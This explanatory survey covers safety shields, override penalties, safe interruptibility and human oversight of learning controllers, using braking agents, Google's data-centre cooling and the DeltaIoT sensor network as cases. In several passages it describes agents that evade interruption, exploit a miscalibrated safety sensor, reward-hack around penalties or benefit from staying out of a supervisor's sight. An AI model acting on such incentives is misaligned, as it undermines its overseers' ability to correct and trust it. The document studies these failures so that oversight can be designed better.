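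Suppose the engineers want the agent to waste little road, so they give it one more point for each metre closer it gets. The agent trains on dry roads, where the shield prevents every crash. Nothing in its experience offsets the extra points, so its return keeps rising until it reaches the 25-metre limit. On the damp road, every approach ends in a collision. The server manager also settled at its limit, but the engineers had chosen to tolerate 95% completion. Here the limit is the point at which, according to the engineers' model, a crash becomes unavoidable, and an error in the model matters more there than anywhere else in the permitted range.

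Some shields push agents towards the boundary even without such a reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) examines action projection, in which the shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. That action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, so the agent explores the boundary far more than the interior. In the paper's experiments, this often left few safe actions for the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very little choice. Small numerical errors were enough to make an action unsafe.

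### What the agent learns from an override

When a shield overrides an agent, the system's designers must decide what to record in the training data. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the step earns a reward of 3. The designers can record that accelerating earned 3, which matches what the agent saw but not what happened. They can record that braking earned 3, which is accurate but credits the agent with a choice it didn't make. Or they can subtract a penalty of, say, 5 and record that accelerating earned −2. They can also store both the penalised proposal and the replacement.

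*Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) describes WiseML, a framework for self-adaptive systems. Engineers supply goals, which become rewards, and invariants, which are safety constraints such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. A monitor predicts the effect of each proposed action using an abstract model, which it updates from sensor data. The monitor blocks actions that would probably break an invariant and lowers the reward for proposing them. The paper presents a design without experiments, and acknowledges that a check may be out of date by the time it finishes. For example, a light may turn red while the monitor is checking whether a car can cross a junction within two seconds.

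Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with replacement, where the shield substitutes any safe action, and masking, where the agent can choose only from safe actions. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a small simulated drone steady, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All the shielded agents stayed safe throughout, while unshielded agents still broke the constraint after their performance had levelled off. Replacement earned the highest reward on average, and a penalty for each override improved both replacement and projection. With the penalty, shielded agents outperformed the average unshielded agent and triggered the shield least often.

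Recording the shield's action as though the agent had chosen it helped with projection but hurt with replacement. This is probably because on-policy algorithms assume that all their data come from the agent's current policy, and a replacement that the agent would hardly ever have chosen violates this assumption. Hamilton and colleagues found this harm on their own pendulum task with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. Agents trained on the shield's actions scored about 851 out of 1,000 with the shield on. With it off, they scored 307, and the pendulum left its range after an average of 65 steps out of 200. PPO agents trained in the other ways scored about 988 whether or not the shield was on.

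Projection also causes a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. If the shield turns a gentle, a firm and a violent acceleration into the same safe action, all three have the same result, and the agent can't learn which was least bad. The paper compares shields that act as part of the environment with shields built into the policy, so that training gradients pass through them. Aliasing did more harm when the shield was built into the policy.

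Penalties also have drawbacks. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a small grid without hitting walls or another moving robot. Only the version that offered the shield three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for overrides found the best route. The penalised versions settled on worse routes. A penalty also becomes part of the objective, so it can produce undesired optimisations. An agent can reduce its penalties by driving safely, or by finding situations in which the monitor fails to detect danger. Krasowski and colleagues accept that reward hacking could defeat the penalty altogether in other environments.

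### Whether agents come to depend on the shield

An agent that has always trained with a shield may never learn to be safe without one. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, largely to find out how often this happens. They used three simulated tasks: the pendulum, and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. The agents used two learning algorithms, four kinds of shield and five ways of combining shield, penalty and training data, with ten random seeds for each configuration. The researchers then tested every agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

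Their answer was "sometimes". The table gives results for PPO agents with a Simplex shield that works by simulation:

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

The same set-up produced no dependence on the pendulum. Within a single row of the table, some of the ten agents became dependent and others didn't, although they differed only in their random seed. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. An engineer who gets an independent agent from one training run therefore can't assume that the next run will produce another.

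The docking rate also misses part of the problem. With another Simplex shield, which used a precomputed safe set, agents trained without a penalty docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the shield on and 83% with it off, so by this measure they did not depend on it. But without the shield they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with a penalty broke them about once in 700 steps. The shield was not the only cause, because agents trained with neither shield nor penalty broke the limits on about half of their steps. The reward had never discouraged speeding, but this caused no trouble while the shield was on.

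The agents that performed well most consistently when tested without a shield had also trained without one and been penalised for each actual violation. Agents can be trained this way only where violations during training are harmless. Hamilton and colleagues also found that much of the earlier evidence for safe-learning methods was weak. When they tried to replicate published comparisons and removed inconsistencies, such as easier starting conditions for the protected agents, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared.

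A more recent experiment, in *Learning When to Act* (2026), found a large benefit from a shield combined with a penalty. Its agents choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one, to save communication. Disabling the shield and its penalty lowered the main performance measure, a time in seconds for which longer is better, from 0.385 to 0.266 on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart that balances a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a drone. The cart and the drone also strayed much further from their targets. Because the test removed the shield and the penalty together, their separate effects are unknown. In another test, agents on the pendulum had a fixed waiting time and learned only the control action. The shield's backup then took control on 80.6% of steps.

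An agent's dependence on its shield would not matter if the shield were perfect and always on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this for a shield that intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set. The paper treats the shield as part of the agent's environment and shows that any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one. The best policy it can learn there, run with the same shield, earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The agent needs no information about the shield and may keep proposing dangerous actions forever. In simulated tests on a standard benchmark, the paper reports no safety violations during training and final performance equal to or better than that of unshielded agents.

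The theorem assumes that a perfect shield exists, that every run begins in a safe state, and that neither the surroundings nor the shield change over time. Under these assumptions, it shows that safety need not reduce performance, contrary to a common complaint. In practice, this favours using the most permissive shield available. However, that shield has no margin for error. In the braking example, it intervenes only at exactly 25 metres. The agent gains the most from this shield if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, nothing else prevents a collision with the obstacle.

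An agent that relies on the shield for its caution is a liability here even while the shield is on, because a single wrong value for braking deceleration makes both fail. An agent that had learned to keep its distance would be a second line of defence on ice. Adding more checks helps only if they don't share the error. Industrial systems do use several layers, as in Google's self-learning control of data-centre cooling, but two layers that both assume braking at 8 m/s² will both intervene too late.

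None of these experiments shows how often that would happen, because the shields had adequate models. Alshiekh and colleagues used exact models in their grid worlds. Krasowski and colleagues added random disturbances to the drone, but within bounds the shield already accounted for. Hamilton and colleagues removed the shield altogether, which is easier to test than leaving a faulty shield in place.

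### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption

People also override agents by pressing a stop button or taking the controls. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied what agents learn from this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and earns more reward. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in, so it loses reward. This may unintentionally teach the robot to stay inside even on dry days.

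They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimate of an action's worth towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

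where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

Suppose that carrying on outside is worth 10 to the robot, being sent in is worth 2, and people send it in half the time. Ignoring the immediate reward and the discount, Sarsa's estimate for going outside is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If sorting boxes inside is worth 7, a robot using Sarsa stays in. Q-learning uses the maximum, 10, as its estimate, so a robot using Q-learning goes outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't, and they give a modified Sarsa that is.

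For Q-learning, the proof assumes a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action infinitely often. Interruptions may become more and more frequent but never certain, or the agent would stop learning about what they prevent. They must also work by changing the agent's actions. If the person's intervention instead appears to the agent as a feature of the world, such as a place where rewards stop, the agent will learn to avoid that place. The result describes behaviour in the limit, so it does not guarantee how the agent will behave at any particular point in training, or that the person will notice the danger in time.

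A drawback of safe interruptibility in the rain example is that the robot learns nothing from being fetched, so it goes out in every shower and someone has to fetch it every time. Penalties for overrides are instead meant to teach the agent to make overrides unnecessary. Both aims are reasonable, and the choice depends mainly on whether the agent can influence what triggers an override. If a shield computes its overrides from a speed sensor that the agent can't tamper with, the agent can avoid the penalty only by slowing down. If the trigger is a supervisor's attention, an agent penalised for each interruption could gain by staying out of sight, so it's safer for it to learn nothing from being stopped.

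### Wider margins and updated models

In the braking example, a shield that always assumed ice, and so a deceleration of 2 m/s², would have stopped the vehicle in time. But with 25 metres of clear road ahead, it could allow a speed of only √(2 × 2 × 25) = 10 m/s, half of what a dry road permits. The vehicle would have to drive more slowly on every dry day to be safe on the few icy ones. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme of this caution, a shield that keeps the car at the side of the road forever. The performance guarantee of Oh and colleagues would no longer apply either, since it requires a shield that forbids only what it must.

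A more cautious shield moves the boundary but doesn't change the agent's incentive to operate right at it. If the shield assumes braking of 2 m/s² and the road allows only 1 m/s², an agent that has settled at the new limit of 100 metres still hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The wider margin makes such failures much rarer, which is a large benefit, but someone still has to choose the worst case in advance.

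The alternative is to let the shield update its model from data. Oh and colleagues survey methods that do this, often by fitting a statistical model of the machine's motion and its uncertainty. These methods generally still need a rough initial model, an initial set of safe states and a backup controller. They ensure safety only with high probability, and many of them scale poorly to complex machines. Krasowski and colleagues describe another approach, by Fulton and Platzer, that gives the shield several candidate models and checks them against the machine's behaviour so far. Its guarantee is absolute if at least one candidate is correct at all times, but does not hold on a road that fits none of them.

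The shield may also not have time to update its model, because it measures the road's grip by braking. If it starts to brake with 25 metres left and needs one second to detect ice, the vehicle has by then covered 19 metres and is still moving at 18 m/s, with 6 metres left. Light test braking along the way would detect ice earlier, but it measures only the road the vehicle has already covered, and it reduces comfort and adds wear.

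Updates can loosen a shield as well as tighten it, and researchers often add learning to make a shield less conservative. After months of dry weather, the data might support assuming braking of 9 m/s² instead of 8. The boundary would move from 25 metres to about 22, and an agent rewarded for closeness would move closer too. Engineers could let the shield tighten itself automatically and require a person to approve any loosening. The vehicle would then stay slow after each icy morning until someone had looked at the data.

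## Google's self-learning control of data-centre cooling

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and data centres use additional electricity to remove that heat with fans, pumps and chillers (large refrigerating machines that cool water). Google (2016) announced that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy it used for cooling by up to 40%. That system only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out by hand. The operators found this too laborious and asked for the same savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

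Every five minutes, this system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors and feeds it to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperatures and future energy use. The system discards combinations that would break a safety constraint, picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there checks the settings against its own constraints before applying them. The fallback is the set of rules that conventional cooling systems use.

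### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms but describe several in only a phrase, so the roles in the table are partly interpretation.

| Mechanism | Main role | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty estimation | prevents | The system discards actions in which it has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | prevents | The cloud software and the local controller each check an action against their own constraints |
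| Constant communication between cloud and plant | detects | A gap in the exchange reveals a lost connection |
| Continuous monitoring | detects | Software watches for violations of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | recovers | A violation moves the plant to a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | recovers | The handover avoids sudden changes to the equipment |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | recovers | The conventional controller takes over when AI control ends |
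| Human override | recovers | Operators can end AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence |

Only the human override can stop an undesired optimisation that stays within the written limits. For example, switching chillers on and off every few minutes might save energy but wear out their compressors. If no constraint limits switching, the action passes both checks, the monitor finds no violation, and the automatic failover doesn't trigger, so an operator would have to notice the problem.

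The two checks can also fail together if they rely on the same thermometer, and Gamble and Gao don't say whether the local controller has its own sensors.

### Savings in a narrow operating range

Google measured efficiency in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. When autonomous control began, the system used 12% less power per ton than the baseline from before AI control. Nine months later it used about 30% less. A plant that once needed 600 kilowatts to deliver 1,000 tons would have needed 528 kilowatts at first and 420 nine months later.

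Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million to over 80 million examples in the same period. That's plausible, but a comparison with the past can't establish it, because weather, new equipment or a change in server load could also have affected the figure, and nine months don't include every season.

Google could probably have saved more energy, but it confined the system to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao don't say how much more it could have saved. The difference between the savings of 40% in 2016 and 30% in 2018 doesn't measure this, because the earlier figure was a maximum and the later one an average.

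Good results inside the narrow range are also weak evidence for widening it. The training data come mostly from conditions that the old rules or the current limits allowed, so the networks' predictions are least reliable for the settings that engineers would want to add. The system can't collect good data about those settings until someone lets it try them.

### Colder water in winter

The system surprised its operators by learning to use cold winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data centre. In written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao said the AI had also suggested spreading the cooling load over more equipment and reducing the flow of water that carries heat away, which operators conventionally increased.

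Nobody had planned these learned optimisations, but Google welcomed them. A fail-safe that treated every unfamiliar action as a failure would have blocked them and removed much of the reason for using a learning system.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar strategy in a later trial and explains why it works. Cooling towers outside a building cool the water that carries heat away from the chillers. If the towers work harder to make this water colder, the chillers need less power. If the towers' power rose from 40 to 60 kilowatts and the chillers' power fell from 300 to 250, the total would drop from 340 to 310, but a monitor that watched only the towers would register a 50% increase and might report a fault.

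Uncertainty estimation discourages novelty somewhat, since networks' predictions tend to be least certain for actions that are rare in their data. Luo and colleagues use an algorithm that they call similar to the one in Google's data centres. It counts uncertainty against an action in 95% of decisions and in the action's favour in the other 5%, so that the agent sometimes tries promising settings on which it has little data. The safety constraints apply in both cases.

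### Who approves a surprise

Under the 2016 system, an operator saw every odd suggestion before it reached the equipment. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and reviewing each for two minutes would take almost ten hours. Operators of the 2018 system therefore set limits beforehand and can end AI control afterwards if they dislike what they see. Gamble and Gao don't say whether anyone reviewed the decision to make the water colder before the system acted on it.

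*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned control of liquid cooling, proposes running the agent in "shadow mode" before it takes over. The agent receives live sensor data and computes its decisions, but the software only logs them so that operators can compare them with the existing controller's. This would reveal many strange proposals at no risk. However, because the existing controller still runs the cooling, operators never see where a series of the agent's own actions would lead. A shadow test that ended in September would also have missed the colder water produced in winter.

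Operators are the obvious people to approve such changes because they know their equipment well, but they may miss costs that appear late or in someone else's budget. For example, running cooling towers harder may increase maintenance, which an objective based only on energy use doesn't include. An approval based on the first month's electricity bill should therefore probably be provisional.

### The trial in two buildings

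Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, tested their agent on a university's chiller plant and on a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent controlled 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Software can enforce the action constraints exactly, but enforcing the sensor constraints depends on predictions.

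For each decision, the agent generated up to 100,000 permitted actions. Ten neural networks, which the team retrained every day, predicted the consequences of each over the next 15 minutes. The agent kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a constrained reading, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, u is the limit and α is a caution factor, set to 1. With a limit of 45°F and a σ of 0.5, a predicted maximum of 44.2°F passes, because 44.7 is below the limit. A prediction of 44.6°F fails at 45.1.

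The team alternated daily between the agent and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. Alternating the controllers gives a much better comparison than a historical baseline, and the rule-based controller was a strong benchmark because engineers had tuned it before the trial. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. The agent kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time but not always, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

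The constraints were difficult to write because facility managers could easily recognise a violation but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some constraints conflicted so badly that no permitted action remained. Others forbade ordinary actions that the old controller took. The team worked with Trane to relax such rules. This was sensible, but it meant that people changed the agent's constraints during the trial, partly to give it more room to save energy.

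The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use from the weather and load without using the settings. Their average error still looked good, but the team found the flaw by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use moved as engineers expected. Ten networks with this flaw could agree closely and all be wrong, so a low σ does not prove that a prediction is good.

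The old controller ran the plant by default and served as the fallback. It took over again if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. Staff could also switch the agent off, and someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume.

One of the agent's discoveries is much harder to classify than the cold water. Each chiller controlled its water temperature with its own sensor, while a master sensor on the shared pipe determined whether the water stayed below the 45°F limit. Some chillers' sensors read 2°F higher than the master, so setting those chillers to 45°F produced water that the master measured at 43°F. The agent learned to set them to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F.

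Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. They are right if the master sensor was accurate. If it read 2°F low, the water was really at 47°F, and the agent had learned to exploit a faulty safety measurement. The agent's energy use and the master's readings would be the same in both cases, so only an independent thermometer or a recalibration could distinguish them. The agent gains from pushing up to the limit whichever sensor is wrong.

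### Why cooling suits a fail-safe

Water and air warm up slowly, so there are usually minutes to detect a bad setting and switch to the older controller, compared with the seventeen seconds Adams had in the X-15. The older controller has already run the plant for a long time, and engineers know roughly which temperatures servers tolerate.

Returning to that controller sacrifices little of the saving. If a system saves 30% and false alarms switch it off for one day in ten, average savings fall to 27%. Engineers can therefore set the alarm to trip early. The trade-off is different when a false alarm disconnects something the pilot needs, as with the X-15's yaw monitor.

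These advantages are weaker in newer data centres built for AI. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned control for cooling, describes clusters in which thousands of processors can jump from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms, which delays it by three to five minutes, so operators overcool the water as a buffer. Phaidra's agent responds to the servers' power draw instead. The company claims this cuts the delay to under 10 seconds and reduces the temperature overshoot by 75 to 80%, so operators can save energy by running warmer water.

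Warmer water would make the old controller a worse fallback. Suppose processors slow down to protect themselves when the coolant rises 10 degrees above its original temperature, and a sudden jump in load heats the coolant by 8 degrees under the old controller but only 2 under the agent. If operators rely on the agent to run the water 5 degrees warmer, the same jump brings the coolant to 7 degrees above the original temperature. If the agent fails and the old controller takes over, the next jump brings it to 13. Slowing down may protect the processors from damage, but the fallback no longer keeps them running at full speed.

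### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have used learned controllers to cool working data centres. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained their controller on existing records and ran it for 2,000 hours in a large production data centre. They report savings of 14 to 21% and no violations of safety or operating constraints. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta trained the controller in a simulator because learning on live equipment risked overheating it. The pilot controlled airflow, but most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a system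 that tests candidate policies on a digital model of the data centre and replaces forbidden actions with the nearest permitted ones.

Most operators remain cautious about letting AI control equipment. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that 71% would let a properly trained AI analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust equipment settings within preset ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Some new products only give advice. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that a deployment announced in October is read-only. It looks for early signs of trouble and advises staff, who make the final decision, as they did with Google's 2016 system, although the purpose is now mainly to find faults.

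Donnellan and colleagues add that operators with experience of specialised AI tend to keep their results private for competitive reasons, which slows adoption by others. The published savings are also hard to compare, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that they may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve. Outsiders cannot be certain what type of learning Google's system uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, and treats the trial by Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues do report that the two algorithms are similar, which is some evidence that Google's system used reinforcement learning.

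### Savings without failure counts

Gamble and Gao state that the system operated safely and dependably, but they don't report how often the local controller rejected an action, how often the failover triggered, or how often operators ended AI control. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the system rarely needed its safeguards or needed them every week. If the failover never triggered in service, the system's safe operation isn't evidence that the failover would work.

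Zhan and colleagues' result of no violations in 2,000 hours is encouraging, but the period is too short to show that violations are rare over a year. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, zero in 2,000 hours is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about 3 per 2,000 hours, or about 13 in a year of 8,760 hours. The result also counts only violations that the sensors recorded, so the record would stay clean if a master thermometer read 2°F low and missed them.

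## A sensor network that meets conditions its model has not seen

The predictions of Google's cooling networks are least reliable in conditions that are rare in their training records. Nobody will create such conditions in a working data centre as an experiment, but researchers can create them in DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network on the computer science campus of KU Leuven in Belgium. Many studies of self-adaptation use DeltaIoT as a test system, mostly through a simulator built on field measurements. The DeltaIoT results below also come from this simulator.

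In these experiments the learner fails because its model is out of date, not because it has learned to exploit its objective. The case is therefore mainly about fail-safes and less about undesired optimisations.

### How DeltaIoT adapts

The network's battery-powered nodes, called motes, control access to laboratories, detect people and measure temperature. They relay each other's data packets by radio to a central gateway, which runs the adaptation logic. Every few minutes the gateway can change each mote's transmission power and, if the mote has two onward links, the share of packets sent over each. Higher transmission power reduces packet loss but drains the batteries faster. Routing around a noisy link also reduces losses, but packets may queue on the other path and arrive late. Typical goals are to lose less than 10% of packets, keep delay below a limit, and use as little energy as possible.

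In a version with 16 motes, the software derives the power settings from the measured signal quality, so it only has to choose the routing. Four motes have two links each and can split their traffic between them in six ways, from 0/100 to 100/0, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. A program called the verifier can estimate the packet loss and energy use of each configuration by repeatedly simulating a model of the network, but checking all of them before every decision is too slow.

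A learned model therefore narrows the choice. In *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces*, Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict which configurations would meet the goals and to rank them by energy use. The verifier checks them in that order until one passes. In a 37-mote version with 4,096 configurations, this cut the number to check by 99.5%, to about 20. If none passes, the system uses a fallback configuration. The verifier also analyses a random 5% of the remaining configurations, which gives the neural network some data on options that would otherwise go unchecked. This exploration takes place in the verifier's model, so testing a bad option doesn't lose any real packets.

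The learned model still depends on the conditions in which engineers collected its data. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023), for example, derives its models from 300 cycles of operation. If no heavy machinery was running nearby during those cycles, the models contain nothing about the interference it causes.

### A second loop above the first

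In *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) add a second feedback loop that monitors the learner and updates its model. In their first DeltaIoT experiment, machinery such as that on a building site occasionally raises the interference. Every 20 cycles, the second loop passes the latest records of interference, message load, packet loss and energy use through autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. It keeps one autoencoder for each pattern of conditions it has met. If every autoencoder's output for the new records differs statistically from its output for the old ones, the loop treats the conditions as a new pattern and retrains the learner on data from it, all without human involvement.

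Over 1,500 simulated cycles, or ten days, the interference raised median packet loss from 5.25% to 8.84% even for an ideal system that always picked the best configuration. Without the second loop, the learner's median loss rose from 6.23% to 19.56%. With the loop, it was about 11.5% under interference.

However, a simpler system that retrained on all its past data in every cycle performed about as well. The accuracy seems to have come from retraining, and detecting novelty mainly saved computing time. The simpler system takes longer to train as its data grows, and Gheibi and Weyns calculate that after 6,500 cycles, or about six weeks, training would no longer finish before the next decision was due.

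### New trade-offs that need a person

Retraining is not enough when the new conditions require a choice that nobody has made yet. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) studies this problem in the 16-mote network. The people responsible for the network mark regions on a chart of packet loss against energy use and rank them by preference. The system then picks a configuration from the highest-ranked region that contains one. A disturbance to particular links can move configurations to parts of the chart that nobody has ranked.

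The original system handles unfamiliar conditions badly. It rejects configurations that fit no region, but after more than ten rejections it assigns each one to the closest region, however poor the fit. It can then treat a configuration with heavy losses as a member of a favoured region.

The second loop works as follows:

1. Every ten cycles, or 100 minutes, it collects the verifier's recent estimates of packet loss and energy use.
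2. It counts the estimates that lie more than about three standard deviations from the centre of every known region.
3. If these make up less than 20% of the total, it does nothing. Otherwise it fits between one and five new regions to them.
4. An operator sees the old and new regions on a chart and can redraw the new ones, for instance to separate a low-energy group from a high-energy one.
5. The operator ranks all the regions again.
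6. The loop installs the new regions and ranking in the adaptation logic.

The fifth step still needs the operator. A statistical algorithm can detect that many configurations now lose 25% of packets and use little energy, but it can't determine whether people would prefer that to losing 15% and changing the batteries sooner.

Gheibi and Weyns simulated 350 cycles, with new conditions from about cycle 250. They compared four systems. The ideal one used regions drawn afterwards from estimates for every configuration in every cycle, which took three days to compute. Two systems kept their original regions and ranking. One of them used an existing learning method to narrow the options, and the other had the second loop but no operator. The fourth had both the loop and an operator. All four lost about 10% of packets before the change. Afterwards they differed widely:

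| System | Mean packet loss | Utility | Ranking error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 17.65% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Original regions, existing learning method | 37.32% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Second loop, no operator | 38.04% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Second loop with operator | 17.96% | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Utility is a score from 0 to 1 that weights packet loss at 0.8 and energy use at 0.2. The ranking error is the average of (r − r*)/(m − 1), where r is the rank of the region the system chose from, r* is the rank the ideal system achieved, and m is the number of regions. With five regions, a system that always chooses from a region ranked two places below the ideal system's has an error of 2/4 = 0.5.

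Detection alone did not help, because without an operator to rank the new regions, the system kept using the old ranking. Packet loss was more than twice the ideal system's, but energy use was only about 2% higher, so an alarm on battery drain would probably have missed the problem.

The full experiment had 24 scenarios, which varied the order in which groups of configurations appeared, people's preferences, and whether an operator took part. Mean utility was 0.79 with an operator and 0.68 without. The operator clearly improved utility in three of the six orders. In the other three, the original regions still gave good results, so unfamiliar conditions do not always cause harm.

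The operator in these tests was simulated, and it applied a preset preference immediately and without mistakes. Gheibi and Weyns knew of no rival method that asks an operator to rank new regions, so they compared theirs with systems that couldn't rank them. The results are good evidence that someone should rank new regions, but they don't show that novelty detection works better than an operator who looks at the chart every morning.

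### Familiar data with a new meaning

Novelty detection can flag an input pattern that the system has not seen before, but it may miss a change in the meaning of a familiar pattern. Gheibi and Weyns call this change target drift. In their intrusion detection example, the same unusual burst of network traffic can be an attack or ordinary weekend activity. A detector that only compares the traffic with earlier traffic would not raise an alarm when the meaning changes.

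The second loop with the operator can miss faults in a similar way, because it checks the verifier's estimates and not the packets that arrive. Suppose water gets into a mote, which then drops a third of the packets it should forward while its radio signal stays strong. If the verifier's model doesn't include such a fault, its estimates remain in a favoured region. Comparing them with the number of packets that reach the gateway would reveal the problem. The version with autoencoders is more likely to detect it, since its records include measured packet loss.

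Gheibi and Weyns also simulated a gas-delivery station that identifies gases with 16 sensors. As the sensors age, a reading that once indicated one gas may indicate another. Whenever the second loop detects a new pattern, an operator checks the five most uncertain of the latest 20 readings. Average accuracy with the loop was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that kept training without it and 0.35 for one trained only once. In a real station, the operator would need chemical tests to label the readings, which can be expensive.

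An undesired learned optimisation can also look familiar. Suppose all 16 motes send equal numbers of packets, and the system learns a routing that loses 4% of the packets from 15 of them and all the packets from the other. Mean loss is (15 × 4 + 100)/16 = 10%, the same as before, so the configuration falls in a familiar region. The network no longer delivers data from one laboratory, but only a separate count for each mote would show this.

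The loop also misses some changes because of the 20% threshold. If only 15% of the estimates fall outside the known regions, it never reports them, even if they include the best configurations available.

### False alarms and late answers

In the first DeltaIoT experiment, the second loop flagged 18 new patterns in ten days, although the experiment included only two long periods of added interference. Some of the extra detections reflected real changes, because conditions varied within those periods and the last two detections followed a gradual change. The loop made 75 checks with a significance threshold of 2.5%, so if its statistical test works as intended, chance should produce no more than about two false alarms on average.

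A needless detection does little harm when the response is automatic retraining. If each detection required an operator to redraw and rank regions, 18 detections would mean almost two interruptions a day. An operator who finds that most interruptions change nothing will probably start accepting the suggested regions without looking closely.

A stricter threshold reduces interruptions but delays the alarm. Even if every estimate becomes unfamiliar at once, two of the ten cycles the loop examines must have unfamiliar estimates to reach 20%. The alarm therefore comes 20 to 110 minutes after the change, depending on when the change falls between checks.

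The operator can take much longer. If conditions change on a Friday evening and the operator responds 60 hours later, the network runs for 360 cycles with the old ranking, longer than the whole simulation. It needs a fallback for that time. Gheibi and Weyns acknowledge that a system with no acceptable option may have to switch to a fail-safe strategy, but they didn't test one. For DeltaIoT, sending at full power over each mote's best link would be sensible. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) gives example figures in which batteries last one to three years at full power, so a weekend would use less than 1% of their charge.

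### Tests that evolve with the system

Practitioners rely mostly on testing and monitoring, but tests written before deployment cover only the conditions their writers thought of. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) propose in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* that the tests evolve with the system. They distinguish hard goals, which a system either meets or fails, from fitness, which should be as high as possible but has no required minimum. In DeltaIoT, keeping packet loss below 10% could be a hard goal and battery life a measure of fitness.

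Each test, which they call a scenario, records a situation, the system's behaviour, whether it met the hard goals, and its fitness. A search algorithm looks for situations that the system handles badly, and the system trains on them, so the search then has to find harder ones. Old scenarios stay in the suite, so interference that made one version of the network fail becomes a test for all later versions. Gabor and colleagues also advise developers to keep the final test data as separate as possible from this process, because a system can become too specialised in the tests it trains on.

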